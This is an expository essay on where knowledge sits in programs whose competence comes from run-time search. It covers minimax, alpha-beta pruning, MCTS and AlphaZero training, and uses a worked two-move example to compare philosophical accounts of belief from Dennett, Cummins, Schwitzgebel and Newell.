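# Attributing knowledge to systems whose competence comes from run-time search

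## How a searching program works and where its knowledge could sit

Some computer programs play chess, prove theorems or answer hard questions well because of work they do after the question arrives. A chess program, for example, generates possible continuations from the current position and compares them before moving. This work is called run-time search. A program's search budget is the amount of search it may do, measured in positions examined, seconds, or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). In the strongest game programs, the search relies on a neural network. The network's weights, the numbers that training fixes, stay the same from question to question however long the search runs.

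That arrangement makes it awkward to say what the program knows. Leela Chess Zero, for example, is an open-source chess engine whose network gives every legal move a probability and whose search uses those probabilities to decide which lines to examine. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which the network's final output ranks the only clearly winning move below another move. When limited to one position, the engine plays the network's top move, so it misses the win every time. With the same weights, it plays the winning move in 53.7% of the puzzles when it searches 8 positions, 92.0% with 128, and 99.1% with 2,048. The puzzles were selected because the network misranks the winning move, and 87.3% of them involve a sacrifice. The network alone does much better in ordinary positions.

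One can say that the engine didn't know the move was good before it searched, since its network preferred another, or that it did, since its normal way of working almost always produces the move. Each answer depends on which part of the engine and how much computation we consider, so it helps to describe the mechanism first.

### The game tree, minimax and the evaluation function

In chess, Go and Hex, two players take turns, both see the whole board, and chance plays no part. A game tree represents the current position as a point, with a branch for each legal move, a further branch for each reply, and so on. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, noted that every chess position must be won, drawn or lost, because every line in the tree ends after finitely many moves. Working backward from the final positions would show which of the three applies.

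The backward procedure, minimax, starts by giving each final position a number that is high when the program does well. A position where the opponent moves then gets the smallest number among its continuations, and a position where the program moves gets the largest. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine numbered final positions. After Black's best replies, White's three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1.

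No program can search every line of play to the end of a chess game. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move and a reply give roughly $10^3$ possibilities, and 40 such pairs give $10^{120}$. Shannon estimated that a machine checking one line per microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. A practical program stops early and applies an evaluation function, a rule that estimates how good an unfinished position is. Shannon's example counted 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and the number of available moves. He warned that such a count can mislead in the middle of an exchange. Just after White captures a queen, the count puts White a queen ahead, even if Black can recapture on the next move. Searching until the captures are over corrects this kind of error.

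*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game programs, traces this pairing of a search function with an evaluation function from a 1952 paper by Alan Turing to Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997. A perfect version of either function leaves little for the other to do. Nim, a game of taking matches from piles, has an exact evaluation rule, and a machine that uses it to look one move ahead plays perfectly. A machine that searched chess to the end would also play perfectly, and it would need to evaluate only finished games. Shannon also mentions a dictionary of the right move for each of the roughly $10^{43}$ chess positions. Such a dictionary is infeasible for the whole game, but chess programs do carry similar tables for endgames with six and sometimes seven pieces. If someone could build a perfect evaluator, a perfect searcher and a perfect dictionary for the same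 game, each would always win from a winning position. An observer who saw only the results could hardly tell which one was playing, so good play alone doesn't show where the knowledge is located.

A searching program can also reach a guaranteed result without generating most of the tree, and the standard technique for this is alpha-beta pruning. In Plaat's example, the program has two moves. The replies to the first move are worth 3 and 6, so that move is worth 3. The first reply it checks to the second move is worth 2. The second move is therefore worth at most 2, whatever the remaining reply is worth, so the program skips that reply. In the best case, pruning reduces the number of end positions the program must examine from a million to about a thousand.

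### Monte Carlo tree search

Alpha-beta programs examine enormous numbers of positions quickly. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, shogi and Go that examines far fewer. AlphaZero examined 80 thousand chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the alpha-beta engine it played, and lost none of their hundred games. Its network makes the search selective. In one forward pass, a single run from input to output, the network turns a position into a policy output, which gives a probability for each move, and a value output, which estimates the result between −1 (loss) and +1 (win).

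The program uses these outputs in Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The search starts with a tree that contains only the current position, the root, and repeats a four-step cycle called a simulation.

Selection comes first. The program walks down the tree from the root, and at each position it follows the move $a$ with the largest score

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}.$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of earlier simulations that took move $a$ from this position, and $n$ is the sum of these counts over all legal moves. $P(a)$ is the probability that the policy output gives to $a$. $Q(a)$ is the average value returned by simulations through $a$, from the viewpoint of the player to move. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the second term. A move scores well if its average value is high, or if the policy output gives it a high probability and the search has rarely tried it. The second term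 shrinks with each visit to $a$ and grows slowly as the search visits other moves, so the search eventually returns to a move it has neglected.

Expansion happens when the walk takes a move whose resulting position is not yet in the tree. The program works out that position from the rules of the game and adds it. In the next step, evaluation, one forward pass supplies the position's value and the probabilities of its moves. (Older versions of MCTS played random games to the end instead, which explains the "Monte Carlo" in the name.) If the game is over in the new position, the program needs no estimate. Leela, for example, scores checkmates and draws exactly, by rule.

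Last, the program backs the value up along the path it took. It adds one visit to each move on the path and updates that move's average with the new value. The sign flips at each level, because what is good for one player is bad for the other. Once the budget runs out, the program plays the root move with the most visits.

Minimax would value a move by the opponent's best reply, whereas MCTS averages all the evaluations it has made below the move. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because the errors in the network's evaluations tend to cancel over a large subtree, while minimax can pass the largest error up to the root.

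It is tempting to read the visit counts as the probability that a move is best. They mean something else. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the shares of visits approximate the solution of a trade-off. The solution is the distribution $y$ over moves that maximises

$$\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P, y),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $y$ has moved from the network's probabilities $P$. The factor $\lambda$ falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations. On a small budget the counts therefore mostly repeat the network's opinion, and on a large one they mostly reflect the values that the search has collected. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) adds a handy way to picture the solution: it is the distribution of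 visits at which all moves have the same selection score. Grill and colleagues also point out a cost of acting on counts. When the search turns up something important, many more simulations may pass before the counts show it.

### The two-move example

A small example that can be worked by hand shows all of this, including the delay. The program has two legal moves, A and B. The network gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. It assigns the position after A a value of +0.3 for the program. In that position, its policy output ranks a reply R highest, and it assigns the position after R a value of −0.9, so R refutes A. It assigns +0.1 to the position after B and to every position below it. Let $c = 1$, let an unvisited move have $Q = 0$, and let ties go to the move with the higher probability. All values in the table are from the program's viewpoint.

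| Positions examined | Score of A | Score of B | New position | Its value | A: visits, average | B: visits, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | root | – | 0, – | 0, – |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | after A | +0.3 | 1, +0.30 | 0, – |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.30 | after A and R | −0.9 | 2, −0.30 | 0, – |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.42 | after B | +0.1 | 2, −0.30 | 1, +0.10 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.36 | below B | +0.1 | 2, −0.30 | 2, +0.10 |
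| 6 | 0.17 | 0.30 | below B | +0.1 | 2, −0.30 | 3, +0.10 |

In the third row, A has one visit and an average of +0.3, so its score is $0.3 + 0.7 \times \sqrt{1}/2 = 0.65$. B has no visits, and its score is $0 + 0.3 \times \sqrt{1}/1 = 0.30$. The search goes down A again and reaches R, and A's average drops to $(0.3 - 0.9)/2 = -0.3$. In the fourth row, A's score is $-0.3 + 0.7 \times \sqrt{2}/3 \approx 0.03$ and B's is $0.3 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.42$, so the search switches to B.

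On a budget of one position there are no visits to count, and the program plays the move with the highest probability, A. On a budget of six it plays B, by three visits to two. In between, on budgets of three and four, the refutation already stands in the tree and the program still plays A, because B has not yet caught up in visits. (The search has not finished with A either. A reader who continues the table will find that the eighth position lies below A again.)

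Minimax over the same positions would rate A at −0.9 as soon as R appeared. MCTS rates it at −0.3, because the mistaken +0.3 stays in the average.

The program assembled the refutation, "A loses to R", from separate forward passes through the same weights, none of which yielded it alone. The weights gave A a probability of 0.7 at the root, but when the search ran them on the positions that followed, they ranked R as the top reply and valued the result at −0.9. The rules supplied those positions, and the backing-up step carried the bad value to the root.

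### How results of search pass into the weights

In AlphaZero the traffic also runs the other way. Training starts from random weights and uses no human games. The program plays against itself, running 800 simulations for every move and choosing moves in proportion to their visit counts. For each position it keeps the shares of visits, $\pi$, and the final result of the game, $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

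$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log P(a),$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term shrinks as the value output $v$ comes closer to the actual result. The second shrinks as the policy output $P$ comes closer to the visit shares. The program then plays new games with the adjusted network, whose better outputs guide a better search, which in turn supplies better targets. For chess, Silver and colleagues ran this loop over 44 million games.

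Suppose the two-move example came up in training and the search stopped at six positions. The visit shares would be 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, against network probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The second term is then $-(0.4 \ln 0.7 + 0.6 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.87$. Its minimum, reached when the probabilities equal the shares, is about 0.67. Each training step on this position moves some probability from A to B. After enough steps, the network alone gives B the higher probability, and the program plays B even with a search budget of one position.

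The policy target, however, consists of two numbers, and R is not one of them. The network is trained on the result of the search, but not on the line of moves that justified it. What the network builds internally to reproduce these results has to be found by experiment. In the board game Hex, Lovering, Forde and colleagues found in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) that concepts show up in the search before the network encodes them.

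The transfer is also partial, because training covers only the positions that occur in the games. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on their 8,648 puzzles and found that it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the winning move. If those positions had come up in training, the policy output would have had the right target. They most likely never did, and for positions like these the weights hold only what the network generalised from others.

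### Candidate places for the knowledge

When someone says that such a program knows B is the better move, the knowledge could sit in any of these places.

- The weights. They are the same before, during and after the search. In the two-move example they produce both the 0.7 for A and the −0.9 for the position after R.
- The activations, the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes one particular position. They exist only for that forward pass. They might carry information that never reaches the outputs, for instance that A is risky even though the policy output favours it.
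- The search code, which holds the selection formula, the backing-up procedure and the rules of the game. Programmers write it and training leaves it alone. AlphaZero's code sets the probability of every illegal move to zero, so its network never has to learn exactly which moves are legal.
- The tree that the program builds during the search, with its visit counts and averages. From the third position on, this is where the line A, R and the value −0.9 stand. It lasts for one game at most. Alpha-beta programs have a counterpart in the transposition table, a store of positions already searched, each with its value, its best move and the depth of the search behind it.
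- The whole system together with its budget. "Plays B here" is true of the program with six positions and false of the same program with one, and it is not true of the weights, the code or the tree taken singly.

Someone who has only a file of weights can compute activations for any position. To get the search tree, they would also need the program's code and would have to run the search again.

A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers partly fits this picture. Writing this reasoning trace is also computation done after the question arrives, with a budget in tokens, and the model's next-token probabilities steer it much as a policy output steers MCTS. Sandmann and colleagues draw the parallel in training too. The model samples several complete traces for a question, a checker marks the final answers, and training makes the tokens of successful traces more likely, so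 that what the sampling found passes into the weights. They also point out, which matters for the puzzles above, that MCTS backs values up through a tree and can overrule a network that gives the right move a low probability. Sampled traces have no such correction, so a right one turns up only as often as the model's own probabilities allow. A model that only writes text also has no separate search code to supply legal steps or compare outcomes. Any procedure for proposing a step, checking it and going back has to come from the weights, and the trace is the only record of what the model has tried.

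## Deciding what counts as knowing

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because anyone who played the rival could usually count on chasing its queen around the board. The rival program contained many explicit representations, meaning states with a definite content that it could use directly, but none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

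Whether the designer's remark was literally true depends on what we require for thinking or knowing something. Philosophers have proposed several requirements, and a system that relies on search can meet some of them but not others.

The two-move example is such a case. The program plays A with a budget of one position. It still plays A with a budget of three or four, although its tree then contains the refutation R, and it plays B with a budget of six. Does the program know that A loses to R, and if so, from what point?

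Most of the literature is about belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most philosophers treat knowing that something is so as a kind of belief, traditionally a true and justified one. In the example, R does refute A, so the remaining question is whether the program has anything worth calling a belief that it does.

### Predicting a program by treating it as rational

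In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, one traces what the machine's physical state will lead to. From the design stance, one follows the instructions of its program. From the intentional stance, one predicts that the computer will play the most rational move, given the rules, the goal of winning and the information it has. Dennett noted that the best programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine like an intelligent human player.

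At that time Dennett thought it made no difference whether we call the computer's information "beliefs" or something more cautious, since the predictions are the same either way. In *True Believers* (1981), he went further and claimed that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour. One of his examples is a chess computer that will not take your knight because it knows of a line of play in which it would then lose a rook.

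Under the intentional stance, the two-move program with six positions knows that A loses to R, because anyone who credits it with that knowledge will correctly predict that it plays B. With one position it plays A, so we can't credit it with that knowledge. The same is true with three or four positions, even though the refutation is already in memory, because the program still plays A and the intentional stance attributes knowledge based on behaviour.

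Attributing knowledge from behaviour also hides the difference between searching and remembering. Dennett imagined two robots that stand in for a person called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely copy Mary's, while Sally arrives at the same actions by a different computational strategy. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, points out that Mary, Ruth and Sally are indistinguishable from the intentional stance. Similarly, a program that finds B by searching six positions and a program whose weights have come to favour B through training both play B here, so both are credited with the same belief. That is fine for an opponent, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether reading the weights would reveal the knowledge.

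Stich's main objection concerns mistakes. Dennett's strategy starts by assuming perfect rationality, including belief in everything that follows from one's beliefs, and weakens that assumption as circumstances require. The starting assumption is too strong for chess, because a player who believed every consequence of the rules would never misjudge a position (logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience). Dennett answers that we need only suppose the system rational enough to reach the implications that matter to it at the moment. He then sets aside the problem of limited powers of inference. But R is the implication that matters here, and with one position the program doesn't reach it.

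Stich illustrates the difficulty with an engineer called Oscar, whose job is to halt factory operations that might cause an explosion. After an explosion, an expert testifies that Oscar's data logically implied a certain equation, which any competent safety engineer would recognise as a sign of trouble. Oscar's defence is that nobody could have known of the implication at the time, because a professor proved the relevant theorem only six months later. Anyone who accepts this defence agrees that Oscar believed the data but not the equation, a state that an ideally rational believer could never be in. The program with one position is in much the same state as Oscar, because it has the weights and rules that would yield the refutation but hasn't yet derived it.

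Otto, another employee in Stich's story, has memorised an order to evacuate the building if a red light flashes, but when it flashes he does nothing. It would be no excuse for him to say that he remembered the plan and saw the light but never thought of ordering an evacuation. With three or four positions the program looks like Otto, since the refutation is in its tree and it plays A anyway. We would look for a hidden motive to explain Otto's inaction, but we can already explain the program's move, because it chooses by visit counts and B's count has not caught up with A's.

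That explanation comes from the design stance. Dennett had no objection to switching stances, so Stich's examples don't undermine the intentional stance as a method of prediction. They are a bigger problem for using it to define what a program knows, because the interesting states of a searching program are those in which it has worked out only some of the consequences.

### Information that a program has without representing it

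In *Inexplicit Information*, Robert Cummins (1986) agreed with Dennett that the queen remark was useful, and asked what it described. Dennett had asked what representations exist in the program. Cummins replied that we should instead ask what the system represents when the program runs. In his example, a program called CHESS has a rule that in certain circumstances makes it a goal to deploy the piece with the highest current rating. If those circumstances usually arise early in the game, when the queen has the highest rating, CHESS will keep constructing the goal "deploy the queen", although its program never mentions early queen moves. Cummins finds this case boring, because CHESS then does represent the goal.

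The correction matters for searching programs because someone who looks only at their files can miss what the search produces. For example, the two-move program's files don't contain the statement that A loses to R. The search produces it at the third position, as an entry in the tree with the value −0.9.

Cummins then turns to the case he thinks Dennett intended, in which CHESS never constructs the goal but still brings its queen out early. Here he speaks of inexplicit information, which is information (possibly false) that a system has even though none of its states has that content. He describes three forms of it.

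**Information in the flow of control.** A program that looks for faults in circuits checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply works, even if it hasn't recorded this anywhere. CHESS could bring its queen out early for a similar reason. Suppose it considers its lowest-rated pieces first and moves on to higher-rated ones only if it finds no acceptable move. If its evaluation also rewards aggressive moves, which are hard to make early in the game, it will reach the queen too soon, as if only a queen move would do.

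The two-move search also contains information of this kind. At its fourth position it switches from A to B, which, with the numbers in the example, it can do only if A's average has fallen below about 0.09. An observer who saw only which positions the program examined, and not the average recorded in the tree, could therefore work out that A had turned out worse than the network's first estimate of +0.3.

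**Information in the domain.** Suppose Cummins gives you directions from your house to his, using only left and right turns and counts of intersections and houses. The directions lead to one particular house, so in a sense they carry the information about where he lives. But they don't state his location, and it doesn't follow from them alone, because working it out depends as much on the layout of the streets as on the directions. If he also gave you directions to Paul's house, you couldn't tell whether he and Paul live in the same place unless you followed both sets, on the road or on a detailed map.

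In the chess version, a program called CHESS uses weak tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents exploit them until only a queen move can protect its knights. Cummins considers it misleading to say that such a program thinks its queen should come out early, because if anyone has that goal, it is the opponent.

Before the search, "A loses to R" is much like the location of the house in the driver's case. The network evaluates one position at a time, and what its evaluations imply about A depends on which positions the rules of the game allow to follow A. Unlike the driver, the program has a map, because its code contains the rules. Searching is like tracing the directions on that map, and the search tree records the address. Someone who has the weights but not the rules has directions without a map, unless training has built something inside the network that anticipates R.

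**Information in rules that the system executes.** Suppose CHESS's program contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". The programmer presumably believed this was good advice, but Cummins denies that CHESS believes it. CHESS executes the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band "executes" the rule to stretch when pulled. CHESS does represent where the pieces stand, because other instructions make it record their positions and it reasons from that record.

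Cummins argues that CHESS does not represent its program, even though the program sits on the computer's disk, because the interpreter, the software that carries out the instructions, reads that file and CHESS does not. He was writing about hand-written rules, but the argument also applies to a network's weights. The software that runs the network reads them, while the search receives only the network's outputs. In Cummins's terms, the system constantly uses the information in the weights but never represents it to itself. Dennett had made a related point in 1971 with a sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but reads no English. The sheikh possesses the information in it in a sense, but a chess computer must possess its information in a stronger sense if that information is to guide its moves.

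### When information becomes belief

Cummins proposes three necessary conditions that separate belief from inexplicit information. A representation must exist in the system, be available as a premise in reasoning, and be open to evaluation by evidence. He leaves open whether anything else is needed.

The tree entry for the line A, R meets all of these conditions fairly well. It exists from the third position on, and the program immediately uses it to lower A's average, which sends the search to B. Later visits to the same line would revise the value. So the conditions seem to hold on a budget of three, while the program is still playing A. But a number that feeds a fixed averaging formula may not be "available as a premise". People can use a belief in many kinds of reasoning, such as explaining a move to a pupil, and the program can use its entry in only one. Cummins doesn't specify how much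 versatility he requires. If we require a lot, no ordinary chess engine believes anything about A, however long it searches.

Cummins also argues that turning a belief into a habit changes what the system knows. A novice who believes that unplugged appliances don't start has to infer, when a toaster fails, that the plug needs checking. An expert system whose memory contains the rule "if it doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in" doesn't need to infer anything. Because the expert system knows what to do and the novice has to figure it out, Cummins rejects the common view that both have the same knowledge in different forms.

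Training on search results causes the same kind of change. The search goes from "A loses to R" to "play B", while the trained network goes straight from the position to B. The network executes its preference for B rather than consulting it as a rule in memory, so Cummins wouldn't call even that preference a belief until the network's output appears.

*On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) reviews a vocabulary that Dennett developed after the queen story, and it fits the example well. Information is implicit if explicit information logically implies it, and potentially explicit if the system could actually derive it. The rules of a game imply the result of perfect play from every position, so all of these results are implicit in any program that stores the rules, but only those its search can reach are potentially explicit. "A loses to R" is potentially explicit before the search and explicit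 after the third position. Dennett reserved "tacit" for information that a system never represents or derives but that still explains what it does, such as the laws of arithmetic in a pocket calculator.

Chandler would describe the queen program as having a tacit desire to bring its queen out, because the purpose of its behaviour is to deploy the queen early. This description doesn't fit the versions of the story in which CHESS overvalues aggressive moves or uses weak tactics in the centre, because in those versions bringing the queen out early is an unintended side effect.

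Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of the view that beliefs are representations in the head, thought that inexplicit cases explain nothing. He allowed that we may speak of beliefs that a system is merely able to derive, but held that only an explicit representation can cause behaviour in the way beliefs do. This seems right for the choice between A and B, since the potential refutation changes nothing until the search has found it. But inexplicit information can still have effects, since the weights produce the −0.9 without representing a rule about such positions. Cummins notes that what a system represents can affect its behaviour only because the system also executes something.

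### How much work it takes to get at the content

David Kirsh proposed in 1990 that explicitness, treated so far as all or nothing, is a matter of degree. In his view, the less computation a system needs to access and use a piece of information, the more explicit that information is. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, contrasts this proposal with the older view of Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who held that a content is explicit if a distinct physical symbol in the system encodes it.

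"5" and "the fifth root of 3125" stand for the same number. A reader gets the number from "5" immediately but has to calculate to get it from the other expression. The amount of calculation depends on the reader, because someone who has memorised the powers of 5 hardly needs any. Similarly, a chess program with an endgame table can look up that a certain six-piece position is won. Without the table, the rules still imply that the position is won, but the program may need a long search to establish this.

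By this measure, the program needs less computation to reach "A loses to R" as the search proceeds. When it has examined only the root, it needs two more forward passes, one to find that R is the likely reply to A and one to evaluate the result. From the third position on, it needs only a single lookup in the tree. After training on this position, the program can choose B in one pass, but finding the refutation may still take two more, as it did before.

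Kirsh also suggested counting information as explicit if the system can reach it in constant time, meaning time that doesn't grow with the size of the problem. This works badly for programs with a fixed budget. One forward pass takes constant time, so everything in the network's outputs counts as explicit, which seems acceptable. But a search of six positions also takes constant time, and so does one of 800, so everything the program will ever find would count as explicit before the search began. Kirsh's measure is useful for comparing how much computation it takes to reach two pieces of information, but not for deciding how much is too much for either to count as explicit.

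Steiner raises a more basic objection, that content can be accessible at a given moment without being accessed then. The network's evaluation of the position after R is always accessible, since anyone can feed the network that position. But it is accessed only when the search reaches that position, and whether the system plays A or B depends on that. Steiner would therefore return to requiring physical presence, though without requiring sentence-like symbols as Fodor does. In his definition, a system explicitly represents a content at a given time if it then contains a distinct physical structure whose function is to carry that content. A structure that carries many contents at once, with no way to tell them apart, does not qualify. The tree entry satisfies this definition, but a network's weights do not, because the same numbers serve every position.

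### Beliefs, and readiness to form them

People hold many beliefs that they aren't thinking about. Philosophers call these dispositional beliefs, and contrast them with occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who finds plaid ties hideous believes this even though they rarely think about it. In 1994, Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs from dispositions to form beliefs. His distinction shows why it is a mistake to say that a chess program already believes whatever its search would reveal.

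Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, uses arithmetic to distinguish dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe. A dispositional belief is one that a person already has but isn't using, while a disposition to believe is a readiness to form a belief on considering the question. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. But most people don't believe that until they do the sum. Before then, they are only disposed to believe it.

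Before it searches, the two-move program has at most a disposition to believe that A loses to R. This case is even clearer than the arithmetical one, because most people have no prior opinion about 112, while the network's initial evaluation favors A. The search then records the refutation in the tree. If the program keeps the tree for the next move, the refutation stays there unused until the search returns to it, which is close to a dispositional belief. If the program discards the tree, it again has only a disposition to believe, and has to find R again.

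Representationalists, who hold that beliefs are representations stored in the mind, have a reason to resist such a strict line. Suppose Cynthia has stored the belief that there are four bottles of beer in her refrigerator. She presumably also believes that there are fewer than five, fewer than six, and so on without end, and she can't have stored all of that. Hartry Field, William Lycan and others therefore discussed tacit beliefs, which a person hasn't stored but can swiftly derive from stored ones. If swift derivation is enough, the program might tacitly believe the refutation from the start, since it needs only two more forward passes to derive it.

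Schwitzgebel thinks that the idea of tacit belief creates more trouble than it removes. Swift derivation also covers the 112 case, where we don't want to speak of belief. And if a system has conflicting representations, it may turn out to believe everything tacitly, since everything follows from a contradiction. The program is exposed to this problem. It values the position after A at +0.3 and the position after R at −0.9, and both can't be right if the opponent is free to play R. (Some philosophers avoid the problem by supposing that a mind keeps its beliefs in separate fragments.)

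Schwitzgebel also complains that nobody could realistically test which of Cynthia's beliefs she has stored and which she derives. Response times might help a little, but too many other things affect them. Game programs are easier to test, because we can read the tree to check whether an entry for A, R exists and count the positions the program examined before the entry appeared. The line between stored and derived is therefore sharp and easy to observe in the tree, but in the weights it is about as unclear as it is for Cynthia. When a trained network outputs B in one forward pass, we can't tell from the output alone whether the network retrieved the answer or calculated it on the way through its layers.

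The distinction also applies to a language model that answers correctly only after writing a long reasoning trace. Like the person who adds the digits of 112, the model was disposed to reach the answer, which is weaker than already believing it.

### Knowing how, and patterns of behaviour

In one sense, the program still knew something before it searched. Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something, such as riding a bicycle, from knowing that something is true. People keep their know-how when they aren't using it. The two-move program knows how to find a refutation like R when its budget allows it to search a few positions. It keeps this know-how even when its budget is too small, just as a cyclist without a bicycle still knows how to ride. The know-how belongs to the whole program, since neither the weights nor the search code could find R alone.

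A program can know how to find good moves without already knowing that a particular move is good. Cummins adds that a system's skill isn't knowledge of the rules it executes. Some philosophers, notably Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, argue that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. Even if they are right, the program would know something like "this is a way to find good moves", and it could know that without knowing that A loses to R.

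Ryle's view of belief gives a different answer. He thought to believe something is to be disposed to do many kinds of things. In an example that Schwitzgebel quotes in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, a person who believes that the ice is dangerously thin tells others so without hesitation and agrees when they say it. No single action is decisive. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), Schwitzgebel adds dispositions to think and feel in certain ways, and argues that there are "in-between" cases, where it is not quite right either to say that a person believes something or to deny it.

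If we leave feelings aside, the program on a budget of three is a good candidate. It plays A, but its average for A has dropped to −0.30, and if it had one more position it would use it on B. Some of its dispositions fit the belief that A is bad and others don't. A dispositionalist doesn't have to choose between them, and can also answer Stich's Otto case by saying that Otto is partly disposed to act on the plan. A representationalist will reply that this leaves out the most informative fact, that the refutation is in memory but the rule for choosing moves doesn't yet reflect it. In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) dispute the advantage Schwitzgebel claims over representationalism.

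The queen program also poses a problem for representationalists. If they accept that it believes in early queen moves because it behaves that way, they give up the requirement of a stored representation. If they deny that it has this belief, they need another account of the remark that it does, which was plainly informative. Cummins's inexplicit information is probably the best account available, because with it we can explain what the remark was about without attributing another belief to the program.

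### Where a log of beliefs would have to look

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, much of the classic literature counted chess computers as believers only on strongly dispositional views of belief, or in a derivative sense, but large language models have made that assumption harder to defend. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should try to describe AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, which are attitudes, such as belief or desire, towards something that can be true or false. One central challenge is recording a system's attitudes over time, which he calls "thought logging". He suggests that a neural network's activations would encode its currently active attitudes, and its weights would encode its dispositional ones.

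For a searching program, that scheme must also cover the search tree. A log of the two-move network would show a preference for A during one forward pass and a low value for the position after R during another, but neither pass need represent that A loses to R. The search combines the two results and stores the conclusion in the tree, which is separate from the network's weights and activations. A complete log of the network could therefore still lack the belief that explains why the program plays B. A language model's reasoning trace has a similar role, except that the model reads its own trace, so what it has written can enter its activations again.

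### The verdicts compared

Which sense of "knowing" to use depends on why one is asking. An opponent who wants to predict the next move does best with the intentional stance. Someone who asks where the knowledge is stored, or whether it could be found in the weights, needs Audi's distinction between having a belief and being ready to form one. Cummins's conditions help to decide whether a given entry in memory amounts to a belief, and Kirsh's measure shows how far the program is from having one. With these choices, the program comes to believe at the third position that A loses to R, three positions before it acts on that belief. The table gives the answer for each sense, assuming that an entry in the tree can count as a belief.

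| Sense of "know" | One position (plays A) | Three or four positions (plays A) | Six positions (plays B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | No | No | Yes |
| Representation that can serve as a premise and is open to evidence | No, the information is inexplicit | Yes, in the tree | Yes, in the tree |
| Low cost of access | Two forward passes away | One lookup away | One lookup away |
| Tacit belief | Only if two forward passes count as swift | Yes, stored | Yes, stored |
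| Belief as opposed to disposition to believe | Disposition to believe | Belief | Belief |
| Knowing how to find the refutation | Yes, but without the budget to use it | Yes, and has used it | Yes, and has used it |
| Pattern of dispositions | Mostly no | In between | Mostly yes |

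## Stating how much computation the attribution allows

In the two-move example, the program has no record that A loses to R when its budget is one position, but it does when its budget is three. The weights, the code and the rules of the game are the same in both cases. So "the program knows that A loses to R" is incomplete without the amount of computation, just as "the station is ten minutes away" is incomplete without "on foot" or "by car".

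One of the most influential accounts of knowledge in AI leaves that amount out on purpose.

### Newell's knowledge level

Engineers describe a computer at several levels, from voltages in circuits through bits and registers to programs that manipulate symbols. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1981) argues that there is another level above the program. An agent described at this level has only goals, possible actions and knowledge, and a single law governs it, the principle of rationality. If the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Newell defines knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that its behaviour follows from this principle.

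This is close to Dennett's intentional stance, but Newell also asked what in the machine corresponds to the knowledge. The answer is easy at the lower levels, where a bit is a voltage and a symbolic expression occupies certain memory cells. Newell argued that knowledge can't be a finite structure of that kind. In a chess position, for example, it might matter to a player who wants to win whether the queen can take the pawn now, whether it can next move, and whether it can if the bishop moves or the rook is ever taken. The list of such facts has no end, so a table of everything the player knows would be infinite.

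Newell argued that even though both the player and the position are finite, an observer who doesn't know how the player thinks can't say in advance where the player's conclusions will stop. The player has a finite data structure and a process that works on it, and "knowledge" names everything the process could produce. In the machine, then, knowledge corresponds to data structures together with the processes that extract things from them. Newell summarized this as "Representation = Knowledge + Access", where access is a computation. Kirsh later graded explicitness by how much computation access requires.

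Part of this is attractive for a searching program because it places the knowledge in the weights and the search code working together, and the two-move program needs both to find R. But Newell held that a system has the knowledge in a data structure even if the processes that would use it take too much time or space. Those limits affect only whether anyone can extract the knowledge usefully. He was equally strict about denying knowledge. On his account, when we say that a chess program can't avoid a draw because it doesn't know about repeated positions, we mean that its present processes would not lead it to the right move however much processing they did.

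By this standard, the two-move program knows that A loses to R even when it can examine only one position, because more of the same processing would find R. At the knowledge level, a machine that searches chess to the end already knows whether White can force a win, however long the search would take, because it needs no further information from outside.

### Knowing everything that follows

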